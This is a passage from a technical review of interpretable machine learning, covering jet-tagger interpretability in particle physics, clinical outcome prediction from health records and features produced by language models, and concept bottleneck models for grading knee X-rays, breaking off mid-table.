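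The choice of the seventh observable was also close to a tie. On the pairs that the two classifiers ranked differently, the chosen observable's agreement with the image network was 0.6207. A plain count of the jet's constituents came third with 0.6205, and adding it to the six known observables gave an AUC of 0.9525. A readable classifier can therefore use the count with almost no loss in performance. Faucett and colleagues tentatively suggest that the tie arises because a tagger can improve by describing either the two prongs of a W jet or the quark and gluon background more precisely. The count helps with the background because gluon jets tend to contain more particles than quark jets.

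Theorists are cautious about both quantities because calculating jets from first principles usually requires observables that barely change when a particle splits into two that move in the same direction, or when it emits another particle with almost no energy. A count goes up by one in either case. Squared shares also fail this test: a particle with a share of 0.4 contributes 0.16, but if it splits into two particles with shares of 0.2, they contribute only 0.08 in total. The highest-ranked candidate that passes the test came 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507, so Faucett and colleagues would not have closed the gap if they had considered only formulas that pass.

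### The cost of the search

Most tasks lack six good observables, so Faucett and colleagues repeated the search starting with only the jet's mass and momentum, which together gave an AUC of 0.9119. The first polynomial added, which responds to energetic particles at small angles, raised the AUC to 0.9382. The second, which responds to faint radiation at wide angles, raised it to 0.9458, and the third addition was a count of constituents. After seven rounds, the AUC was 0.9528 and the agreement with the image network was 0.974. The classifier then used nine numbers instead of 1,024, and several of them were quite unlike the observables physicists had designed for the task.

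The guided search takes little compute because it trains only one small network per round. Scoring a candidate only requires checking how it ranks pairs, and Faucett and colleagues used a random sample of 50 million pairs. A brute-force search trains a new network for every candidate in every round and keeps the candidate whose network agrees best. They cut the list to 486 candidates to make this feasible, but six rounds still required training about 2,900 networks. Brute force needed six polynomials instead of seven to match the image network's AUC, but the guided search finished before brute force had completed its first round.

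Choosing one observable at a time can miss observables that are useful only in combination. In the two-coin example, the search would pass over both coins, because each is useless individually, unless "same or different" was already on the list. The search also could not have found four of the six known observables, because they are ratios of energy flow polynomials and its list contained no ratios. Faucett and colleagues consider this acceptable because they want observables that are informative individually, which are also the easiest to interpret.

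### Naming the directions inside a quark–gluon tagger

This search uses only the network's output. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studies a tagger's internal numbers instead. The tagger separates jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons, which is a harder task because both usually have one prong. Gluons carry a larger strong-force charge and radiate more, so their jets tend to be wider and contain more particles. The tagger, a small version of the ParticleNet network, takes in the momentum, direction and type of up to 100 particles and summarises each jet in 64 numbers before classifying it.

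Vent and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 64 numbers. This method finds uncorrelated weighted sums of the numbers, called directions, along which the jets differ most. A classifier given only the first five directions recovered the tagger's AUC of 0.902. The first three gave 0.891, and the first alone gave 0.879.

They then looked for known observables that correlate with each direction. The first follows the number of particles, with a small contribution from the variety of particle types. The second follows how the jet's energy is distributed around its axis. The third follows fragmentation, or whether a few particles carry most of the momentum or many share it. They found no single observable that matched the fourth. The fifth was related to the share of energy carried by charged particles. A different compression method, trained ten times, produced three numbers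 with an AUC of 0.902 and mostly the same physical associations, so the physical interpretations do not depend on a single training run.

But the named observables contain less information than the directions they describe. A classifier given only the particle count had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.879 for the first direction, which the count is supposed to describe. Seven named observables together reached 0.884, little more than that one direction and clearly less than the full tagger. The first direction therefore carries information about a jet's origin that the particle count lacks, a problem similar to leakage in concepts. Replacing the directions with the named observables would make the tagger more readable but less accurate.

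In *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*, Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025) addressed this mismatch before training by building networks whose learned features must satisfy the theorists' conditions on splitting and faint radiation. Energy flow polynomials corresponded to the main directions of these networks' learned representations but fitted those of an unconstrained network poorly. The constrained networks also varied less between training runs when the researchers added faint particles to the jets.

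### Shapley values with correlated features

Seven named features are few enough for an exact Shapley calculation, but Vent and colleagues found that the results can still be misleading. They trained a classifier on four standard observables, including the jet's particle count and its width. Narrow jets are usually quark jets, yet the Shapley values for a small width favored a gluon.

The problem lay in the standard Shapley calculation, not the classifier. Wide jets tend to have many particles, and the classifier had correctly learned that a narrow jet with many particles is probably a gluon jet. But the calculation fills in features from other jets as if the features were independent, so it gives too much weight to unusual combinations, such as a narrow jet with a very high particle count. When Vent and colleagues added more correlated features, the apparent effect of another observable,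 which measures correlations between pairs of particles, reversed, although its physical meaning was the same.

They replaced the width with a ratio that is almost uncorrelated with the particle count. With three nearly uncorrelated features, the Shapley values agreed with the physics and with the order of the directions. Having a few well-named features is therefore not enough for this kind of explanation if the features are strongly correlated.

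### Formulas in place of networks

A short formula avoids the attribution problem, because a reader can see how the features combine. Vent and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program evolves formulas, as in Cherrier and colleagues' work, and keeps those that are both accurate and short. For the particle count n alone, one result was

score = tanh(850.9 / n²),

where tanh is a curve that levels off at 1 and a higher score means that the jet is more likely to come from a quark. A jet with 30 particles scores 0.74 and a jet with 60 scores 0.23. Even the cruder formula 17.7/n has the same AUC, 0.839, because any formula that falls steadily as n rises ranks the jets in the same order. The more elaborate versions only bring the score closer to the actual probability of a quark jet.

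A feature that is weak by itself can be the best partner for a strong one. The ratio that replaced the width has an AUC of only 0.637, but a formula that combines it with the particle count reaches 0.860, the highest of any pair Vent and colleagues tried. With seven observables to choose from, the program produced a formula that uses five:

score = 0.89 · tanh³[ 0.008C² / (p²(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008·S·r + 0.56/n ] + 0.061.

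Here n is the particle count in hundreds, r is the ratio that replaced the width, S measures the variety of particle types, p measures how concentrated the momentum is in a few particles, and C measures how momentum and angle vary together across pairs of particles. The AUC is 0.874, the same as for a network trained on all seven observables.

Physicists can easily read parts of this formula. The last term inside the brackets lowers the score as the number of particles rises, as theory predicts. Physicists can also find oddities that would be hard to notice in a network. Nothing in the physics of quarks suggests that 0.29 is a special value of C, yet the first term grows without limit as C approaches it. The formula therefore gives a jet with C close to 0.29 nearly the maximum score of 0.951, whatever the jet's particle count.

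Vent and colleagues ran the program five times at the same level of complexity and obtained five different formulas, each with an AUC of 0.874. One of them contains a ninth power. Because several formulas fit equally well, the individual terms of any one are weak evidence about how any network works. The program also fitted its formulas to a network that already received the named observables, not to the original tagger, whose AUC was 0.028 higher.

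### Inside jet transformers

Many recent taggers are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads determine how much each particle's representation draws on the others. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small one with 16 heads to recognise top-quark jets. They switched heads off one at a time to find the most important. With only the top six active, the AUC was 0.953, or 97.3% of the full network's 0.979. That percentage overstates how much performance remains, because guessing already scores 0.5; the six heads keep about 94% of the improvement over guessing. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well, so the selected heads are a good subset but not the only one.

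Rai and Ganguly studied what the network represents using probes, which are linear models trained to predict a known observable from the network's internal numbers. The best probes predicted 97% of the variation in jet mass and 94.5% of the variation in an observable designed for two-prong jets, but 80% and 67% for two observables designed for three-prong jets. The lower figures are surprising because a top-quark jet has three prongs. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the network solves the easier problem of finding the W boson that the top quark produces when it decays.

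The probes support that idea but don't settle it, because a successful probe shows only that information is available, not that the network uses it. A probe could predict 86% of the variation in jet mass from the numbers entering the first attention layer, before any head had acted. The choice of probe also matters. When Rai and Ganguly applied the network's own final stage to the output of its last particle-processing layer, the AUC was 0.111, far worse than guessing. A newly trained probe reached 0.977 on the same numbers, so the information was present in a form that the final stage could not use directly.

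Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, tested more directly whether transformers rely on the same particles as a known observable. They shifted the particles' measurements slightly and used the changes in the tagger's output to estimate how strongly each pair of particles jointly affected it. They then compared the ranking of pairs with each pair's contribution to an energy correlator, which sums z_a z_b θ_ab over pairs like the simple polynomial above. On two-prong jets, the rank correlation was about 0.3 for the Particle Transformer, which receives physical features of particle pairs as an additional input, and close to zero for an ordinary transformer. The match was weaker for groups of three particles.

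Yet the two designs were almost equally accurate. The best ordinary transformer classified 81.9% of jets correctly among ten types, compared with 82.8% for the best Particle Transformer. A tagger can apparently perform well without depending on the pairs that dominate the physicists' observable. Part of the difference in reliance on these pairs may come from the method, since the model that Laatu and colleagues used to approximate each tagger's responses fitted the ordinary transformer less well.

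Other taggers receive engineered features alongside the raw input. The transformer in *This is SParTA* (Baruah, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 140 particles and 53 jet-level observables, including the mass, the particle count and many energy-correlation ratios. On quark and gluon jets, it reaches an AUC of 0.920 with about 300,000 parameters, matching a Particle Transformer seven times its size. Baruah and colleagues supply the observables so that the network does not have to compute them, as the masses did for the shallow network on HIGGS. Their main comparison covers 30 versions that differ in depth, width and the number of particles treated in detail, so it does not show how much the observables contribute to the result. The observables also do not make the tagger readable, because the network can still use every particle.

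### The candidates, the simulator and the reader

Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate the choice of candidates, and doubt that they would want to, because the candidates determine what the answer can mean. Particle physicists had spent years developing a family of formulas broad enough to describe almost any pattern of energy in a jet. The classifier with 486 polynomials slightly outperformed the image network, which indicates that the family was effectively complete for this task. Few other fields have such a complete list. Without one, a failed search could mean that the network uses something new, that the list of candidates is too short, or that the search cannot build the right combination.

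The jets in all of these studies are simulated, and simulators differ in how they model quarks and gluons turning into ordinary particles. Vent and colleagues trained their taggers on jets from the simulator Pythia and tested them on jets from another, Herwig. The full tagger's AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.804, and the five-observable formula's fell from 0.874 to 0.801. Changing simulators lowered AUC much more than replacing the tagger with a formula did. It also erased nearly all of the full tagger's advantage, some of which may have come from details specific to Pythia. The formula does not prevent the drop in AUC, but it helps physicists trace it because its named inputs include particle count and fragmentation, which are known to differ between simulators.

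Faucett and colleagues similarly argue that physicists can measure and calibrate each of their seven observables separately, which is much harder for 1,024 cells whose values vary together. This is a practical advantage even if nobody fully understands the classifier. The final stage is still a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and about 183,000 parameters, so on Søgaard's account it remains opaque.

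Only a small group of people can understand all seven observables. A jet's mass and particle count can be explained to most people in a sentence, but the seventh observable requires some knowledge of jet physics and algebra. Even specialists have trouble interpreting this family of formulas. Vent and colleagues, who also tested about a thousand energy flow polynomials, write that individual polynomials do not yet correspond to clear concepts and that the larger ones become increasingly opaque. Faucett and colleagues interpreted the selected polynomials themselves, but did not test whether other physicists, given the same seven numbers for a jet, could predict how the classifier would rank it.

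## Predicting patient outcomes from counted events, learned vectors and model-written features

Physicists could measure how much worse a classifier performed when it received masses instead of momenta, but they had little evidence of what people gained from being able to read the inputs. An early example of such a gain comes from medicine, where researchers in the mid-1990s found a dangerous error in a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They could find it because the model's inputs had names and its rules were short enough to read.

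### A rule about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict each pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

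A less accurate program, which learned if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

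The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing from the same patients, but nobody could see it in them, even though asthma was one of their inputs. The project could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it chose logistic regression instead because the networks might contain other errors of this kind that nobody had found. Named inputs were therefore not enough to expose the error, because people also needed to see how the model used each one.

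Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets with a model designed to be both readable and accurate. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and described each with 46 inputs, such as age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. The model is additive, like the one that did poorly on HIGGS:

log-odds of death = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k).

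Each f_j is a curve that gives the risk points for one input, and each f_jk is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can inspect the whole model in 56 plots. Caruana and colleagues applied the same method to a much larger set of records to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths, 46 inputs (AUC) | Readmission, 3,956 inputs (AUC) |
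|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models into one that is hard to read, and neither had a meaningful advantage here. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but on the same pneumonia data, the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02, similar to the additive model's margin of 0.014.

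The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. A doctor can correct this by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. The doctor can't determine from the data how much asthma should raise risk, because most of the asthmatic patients received intensive care.

Other plots revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, perhaps because such patients seek or receive care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and explains that nobody had looked for problems with chest pain or heart disease because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about either.

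The strange shape of the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Zero meant that nobody had measured the rate or that someone had judged it normal, and no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120. The input contained an actual heart rate only when the rate was abnormal, so a reader who saw just the name "heart rate" would have misunderstood it.

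The readmission model was harder to read because it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues listed the terms that contributed most to a particular patient's prediction rather than trying to examine them all. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays in total (40), in the past year (19), in the past six months (10) and in the past three months (4). A doctor can follow this explanation, but it doesn't reveal faults in the thousands of terms that matter for other patients.

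### Turning a record into counts

A raw hospital record is a long sequence of events, each with a time and a code for a diagnosis, prescription, procedure or test result. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) released the coded records of 6,739 patients at Stanford's hospitals as a public benchmark. The average patient has 6,174 events, and the longest record has almost 200,000.

Suppose a doctor wants to predict on 25 May 2026 whether a patient who is about to go home will return within 30 days. An invented record might contain these events:

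| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2021 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes |
| 12 November 2023 | Diagnosis: heart failure |
| 14 January 2026 | Hospital admission; diagnosis: heart failure |
| 15 January 2026 | Prescription: furosemide, a diuretic |
| 20 May 2026 | Hospital admission; diagnosis: heart failure; creatinine 1.8 mg/dL |
| 22 May 2026 | Prescription: furosemide |
| 24 May 2026 | Creatinine 1.3 mg/dL |

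Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. An engineer can turn this record into one row of numbers by dividing time into two windows, counting each kind of event in each window, and keeping the latest test result:

| Feature | Last 365 days | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure diagnoses | 2 | 1 |
| Diabetes diagnoses | 0 | 1 |
| Diuretic prescriptions | 2 | 0 |
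| Hospital admissions | 2 | 0 |
| Latest creatinine | 1.3 | none |

Every number in the row has a plain meaning, and anyone with the record can check it. But the row no longer shows that creatinine fell from 1.8 to 1.3 in four days. A patient whose creatinine had risen from 0.9 to 1.3 would get the same value, although that patient's kidneys might be failing. Two admissions in one week also look the same as two admissions eleven months apart. An engineer can restore these details by adding features for trends or shorter windows, but each one makes the table larger.

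Real records contain thousands of different codes, many of them rare, so engineers usually group them. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, mapped diagnoses and drugs to 388 standard categories, such as "ischemic heart diseases" and "beta blocking agents". For category g and window w, the feature is

n(g, w) = Σ 1[code j belongs to g and time j falls in w],

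where the sum runs over the patient's events and each bracket counts 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Grouping the codes improved performance on every task that Gao and colleagues tested, so the coarser and more familiar categories were also the more accurate ones. With two windows, each patient has 776 features. A doctor could explain any one of them, but nobody could keep track of them all.

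### Counts against learned vectors

A network can instead learn its own representation of the record. Wornow and colleagues released one such network, CLMBR-T-base, with 141 million parameters. They trained it on the records of 2.57 million patients to predict the next code from the preceding ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its internal state is a vector of 768 numbers, which a simple classifier can use to predict an outcome. The vector is almost exactly as long as Gao and colleagues' table of counts, but its numbers, unlike the counts, have no names.

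Wornow and colleagues compared CLMBR with counts on 15 tasks, using increasing numbers of training examples. For the counts, they used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. CLMBR did better on average in each of four groups of tasks with 64 or fewer examples of each outcome. It had already learned from millions of records, while the trees had only the examples. With more examples, counts did better at predicting new diagnoses. Wornow and colleagues suggest that a few codes may be closely tied to a diagnosis, a pattern trees can learn easily, and that learning to predict the next code is poor preparation for predicting events up to a year away.

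Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, found a similar pattern. They used two of the Stanford tasks, whose full training sets contain roughly 1,300 to 1,400 patients, and two tasks on MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records from Boston.

| Task (AUC) | Counts, 16 examples | CLMBR, 16 examples | Counts, all data | CLMBR, all data |
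|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 0.679 | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.691 |
| Pancreatic cancer within a year, Stanford | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.781 | 0.706 |
| Death in intensive care, Boston | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 25 conditions in intensive care, Boston | 0.553 | 0.549 | 0.848 | 0.782 |

Counts gained more from additional data on all four tasks, though only slightly more on one. On readmission, CLMBR did worse with all the data than with 16 examples, which may be due to chance or a poorly tuned final classifier. CLMBR also had to use translated codes on the Boston data, because Boston and Stanford record events differently.

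Gao and colleagues used eight of the Stanford tasks and added a third method, in which a language model reads the coded record and writes a short summary, and a smaller text model makes a prediction from the summary. For each method they report the best of several versions. These are the AUCs when they made one prediction per patient, at the earliest opportunity:

| Task | Counts | CLMBR vector | Written summary |
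|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of a week or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

Counts beat the CLMBR vector on every task except lupus. On another measure, which gives more weight to whether the highest-ranked patients have the disease, counts did better on lupus too. The summaries' large lead on lupus is weak evidence, since only 19 patients in the benchmark's test set have a new lupus diagnosis.

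In a more recent comparison on the same benchmark, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) found instead that CLMBR did better than counts on average over all 15 tasks (*LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*). The two teams used different time windows, selections of patients and final classifiers. In Gao and colleagues' tests, changing the classifier alone moved CLMBR's AUC for readmission from 0.696 with boosted trees to 0.632 with another classifier. A difference of a few hundredths between counts and CLMBR is therefore weak evidence about whether using named features reduces accuracy.

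CLMBR is no longer the strongest learned representation. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) compares XGBoost, a boosted-tree method for tabular features, with six newer record models at a large urban medical centre. The best record model had a higher AUC than XGBoost on six of seven tasks, including readmission (0.784 against 0.732) and death (0.963 against 0.875). For death, the share of patient pairs ranked wrongly fell from 12.5% to 3.7%. XGBoost scored slightly higher on stroke, at 0.872 against 0.869.

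*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) also reports an advantage for pretrained record models. One predicted cancer three years ahead better than XGBoost did one year ahead. But the XGBoost model received only diagnoses, so some of its disadvantage may come from missing data rather than from the form of its features.

Improving the named features can recover part of the difference. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) enriched its features with an ontology, a map of how medical terms relate to one another. This raised a boosted-tree model's AUC by 0.028, to 0.741, but raised logistic regression's by only 0.010.

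### Asking a language model for features

Much of what doctors know about a patient is in their notes. Codes capture this information poorly, and extracting it by hand is slow. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether cancer would return within five years in 147 men treated for prostate cancer. An important clue is how much of each biopsy sample contains cancer. One report may state this as a percentage and another as a length, so a reader has to divide, for example, 4 mm of cancer by a 16 mm sample to get 25%. Reports also differ in how they name regions of the prostate and group the samples. Oncologists and data scientists took about a year to define and extract the features.

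Wang and colleagues then built SNOW, a system of language-model programs that follow the same procedure. One reads the notes and proposes features that might predict the outcome, with instructions for finding them. A second goes through each patient's notes and fills in the values. A third compares a sample of each feature's values with the notes and decides whether to keep the feature, drop it, clean it up, or extract it again with better instructions. It rechecks revised features until it keeps or drops them. When a feature combines others, such as the highest value across several regions, another program writes code to calculate it.

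The researchers added each set of features to a baseline of age, blood tests and other structured data, and trained a logistic regression model on each combination. The baseline alone had an AUC of 0.691. The clinicians' features raised it to 0.771 and SNOW's to 0.761. When a language model extracted the clinicians' features by following their instructions, the AUC was 0.732. None of 14 automatic text representations improved on the baseline. They ranged from word counts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent text.

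The embeddings' failure fits Turgeman and Tirer's account of how having many dimensions hurts a classifier trained on few examples. Only 11 of the 147 men had a recurrence, so about seven of these cases were available for training at a time. The small number also makes the comparison between SNOW and the clinicians very uncertain. Each test group contained three or four men whose cancer returned, and ranking one of them differently could change the AUC considerably. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 different divisions of the patients, but this did not add any new patients.

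In a revised analysis, the same team reported scores of 0.767 for SNOW and 0.762 for the clinicians. SNOW took 12 hours to produce the features, with 5 hours of clinician oversight. The team estimates that this oversight took about a forty-eighth of the expert effort needed to produce features manually, which would have been roughly 240 hours. The estimate leaves out the year of experience that Wang and colleagues drew on when they designed SNOW. The team also applied SNOW to 2,084 patients with a type of heart failure, where it reached an AUC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 for death within a year. Both scores were higher than those for structured data and embeddings, but the cohort was too large for clinicians to extract features by hand for comparison.

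Demirel and colleagues used a language model to define features for coded records instead of notes. For each task, the model read the records of 40 patients, half of whom had the outcome, and wrote a rubric specifying in detail what to extract. The rubric for hypertension divides blood pressure readings into those from the last 30 days, the preceding five months and earlier, and specifies the average, maximum, variability and trend, which preserves some of the information that simple counts lose.

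With ten training patients per outcome, the completed rubrics had an average AUC of 0.649 over the 15 tasks, compared with about 0.60 for counts, CLMBR and an embedding of the unprocessed record. With all the data, the rubrics reached 0.763, compared with 0.725 for CLMBR. Rubrics helped most at predicting abnormal blood tests, which depend on a few recent measurements and drugs. CLMBR was still better at predicting hospital stays, readmission and transfers to intensive care, with an AUC of 0.818 compared with 0.786 for the rubrics.

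These scores come from a version that is only partly readable. A person can read the completed rubric, but an embedding model with about eight billion parameters then converts it into unnamed numbers for the final classifier. Another version gives the features directly to boosted trees as a table. It did noticeably worse than the first version with few patients, nearly matched it with all the data, and was the best method for blood tests.

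Demirel and colleagues also had the language model write a free-form summary of each patient and interpret the facts. This raised the AUC to 0.701 with ten patients per outcome and 0.772 with all the data. In one example, the summary includes falling sodium levels, a new diuretic and the conclusion that the patient has an elevated risk of low sodium. The final classifier therefore receives the language model's own prediction along with the evidence. Removing such judgments lowered accuracy when there were few training patients but hardly changed it with all the data. A doctor can read the judgment and disagree with it, but can't see how the language model weighed the evidence.

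### Checking features from an opaque encoder

A reader can verify more of a system if the language model is no longer the encoder when the system is in use. In one of Demirel and colleagues' versions, a language model writes a program that fills in the rubric, and the program then runs without the model. The AUC is almost the same. A programmer can read the code and run it again to get the same values, so the opacity of the model that wrote it matters little. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the language model only proposes rules and the system selects among them using openly stated statistical criteria.

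This solution works less well for free text. Wang and colleagues tried to extract features with fixed rules and found that most of the biopsy details varied too much in wording and layout. A language model therefore has to read each note, and people can check only its answers. If the model's answer is that a child lost consciousness, a doctor can check it by looking for the sentence in the note, but checking the opposite answer requires reading the whole note.

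A doctor can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of answers. If 10 of 200 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%. But the overall rate does not show whether the mistakes are concentrated in one hospital or among the sickest patients, where they could distort predictions. SNOW leaves most of this checking to another language model, which may misread a note in the same way as the first.

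People who examine the features as a group can find other faults. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a model to detect brain injuries in children who arrive at an emergency department after a blow to the head. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions and answered them from the notes, and logistic regression used the answers to five. After each round, a pediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed the result together and changed the instructions or the data.

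The first model had an AUC of 0.92, but two of its five questions looked suspicious. One was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. The team discovered that many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes, and removed those cases. The other was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard test of consciousness. This described what the doctor had written rather than the child's condition, so the team required later questions to be about the patient. An embedding of the same notes could have contained both signals without anyone noticing.

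In the second round, a normal result on the coma scale appeared to raise the risk of injury. The team responded by accepting only questions whose weights had the direction the language model predicted. Because this selection guaranteed sensible directions, they were no longer evidence that the predictive model had learned something sensible from the data.

The third model scored 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Giving the campuses equal weight raised the second score to 0.80 and left the first unchanged. The final model adds 1.58 points for loss of consciousness, 0.73 for an altered mental state, 0.25 for headache and 0.08 for head trauma, and subtracts 0.22 for a normal gait. A doctor can add these up by hand. The head trauma feature puzzled the team, since all the children were there for a head injury. The language model's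 answers showed that in about 5% of cases the notes mentioned only a suspected injury that no one had witnessed.

The final AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for PECARN, the rule that emergency doctors most often use for this purpose, and 0.88 for a longer, unrefined list of risk factors. PECARN was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to miss as few injuries as possible and did not fit it to these two hospitals. The longer list combined factors that PECARN's developers had considered with others from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, so it was only a stand-in for what a doctor would write.

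The people who found these faults had helped build the model and could look up individual notes. Feng and colleagues did not test whether emergency doctors outside the team would notice the same faults, or whether seeing the five answers would help them decide which children to scan.

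## Grading knee X-rays through findings that radiologists name

A language model can look for words in a doctor's note, but an X-ray contains only brightness values, so engineers have to train a detector for every finding they want to name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this for knee arthritis in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their network graded X-rays from ten named findings and was as accurate as an ordinary network that used the whole image. The scores are now dated, but later concept models still follow the same basic design.

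### The grade and the findings behind it

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. Radiologists rate its severity on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which *U2-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for medical image models, summarises as follows:

| Grade | Severity | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No signs of osteoarthritis |
| 1 | Questionable | Doubtful narrowing of the joint space, possibly tiny bone spurs |
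| 2 | Mild | Definite bone spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate | Several moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity |
| 4 | Severe | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity |

Sclerosis is a hardening of the bone next to the joint. Grading involves judgment, and *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) notes that radiologists often disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings.

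A doctor who doubts a network's grade needs to know which findings led to it. A heat map does not show this, as *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* notes for lung scans. On a knee X-ray, a highlighted joint edge could mean that the network responded to a bone spur or to a narrow gap between the bones.

### From pixels to findings to grade

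The two steps of a concept bottleneck model can be written as

x → c → y.

Here x is the X-ray, c is the list of findings and y is the grade. A detector g converts the 262,144 brightness values of a 512 by 512 image into ten scores for findings such as narrowing on the inner side of the knee. A predictor f converts the ten scores into a grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues built g from ResNet-18, an existing image network with millions of parameters. Their f was a small network with about 3,150 parameters, still too many to read like a scoring rule. But a radiologist can adjust one score at a time and see how the grade changes.

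Training requires a radiologist's score c_j for each finding j and a grade y for each image. Two losses measure the model's errors:

concept loss = Σ_j (g_j(x) − c_j)²,

task loss = (predicted grade − y)².

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

| Training | What f receives during training | What g learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Radiologists' findings | Radiologists' findings |
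| Sequential | Scores from a finished g | Radiologists' findings |
| Joint | Scores from g while g is still changing | Radiologists' findings and grades |

With independent training, f learns how radiologists' findings relate to the grades they assign. In use, however, f receives g's scores, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on g's scores. If g is poor at recognising sclerosis, f can learn to give sclerosis less weight. Under both methods, the grades do not affect what g learns.

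Joint training adjusts g and f together to minimise

task loss + λ · concept loss,

where λ sets how much a wrong finding counts relative to a wrong grade. Koh and colleagues measured findings in standard deviations. At λ = 1, moving an accurate score one standard deviation away from the radiologist's value adds 1 to the loss. At λ = 0.01 it adds only 0.01, so the move pays off if it reduces the squared error of the grade by more than that. Joint training can therefore improve the grade by changing what the scores mean. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

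### Correcting a finding

In an invented example, f is a weighted sum of three findings, each scored from 0 to 3. The predicted grade also runs from 0 to 3, because Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1 and lowered the others by one. On their scale, 1 is mild and 2 is moderate.

| Finding | Weight | Detector's score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-space narrowing | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
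| Bone spurs | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sclerosis | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted grade | | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The radiologist notices that the patient had bent the knee slightly, which made the gap look narrower than it is, and changes the narrowing score from 2 to 1. The predicted grade falls from nearly moderate to closer to mild. This correction, called an intervention, changes a number in the model, not the knee, so it can improve a prediction even when the finding does not cause the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis without causing it.

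A correct intervention can also make the prediction worse. Suppose the detector scores narrowing one point too high and bone spurs one and a half points too low. The first error raises the predicted grade by 0.6 and the second lowers it by 0.6, so the grade is right. A radiologist who corrects only the narrowing makes the grade 0.6 too low.

### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of the disease. Each observation is one knee at one visit. They trained the models on 21,340 observations and tested them on 11,320 from other people. The table gives the root-mean-square error, measured in grades.

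| Model | Error |
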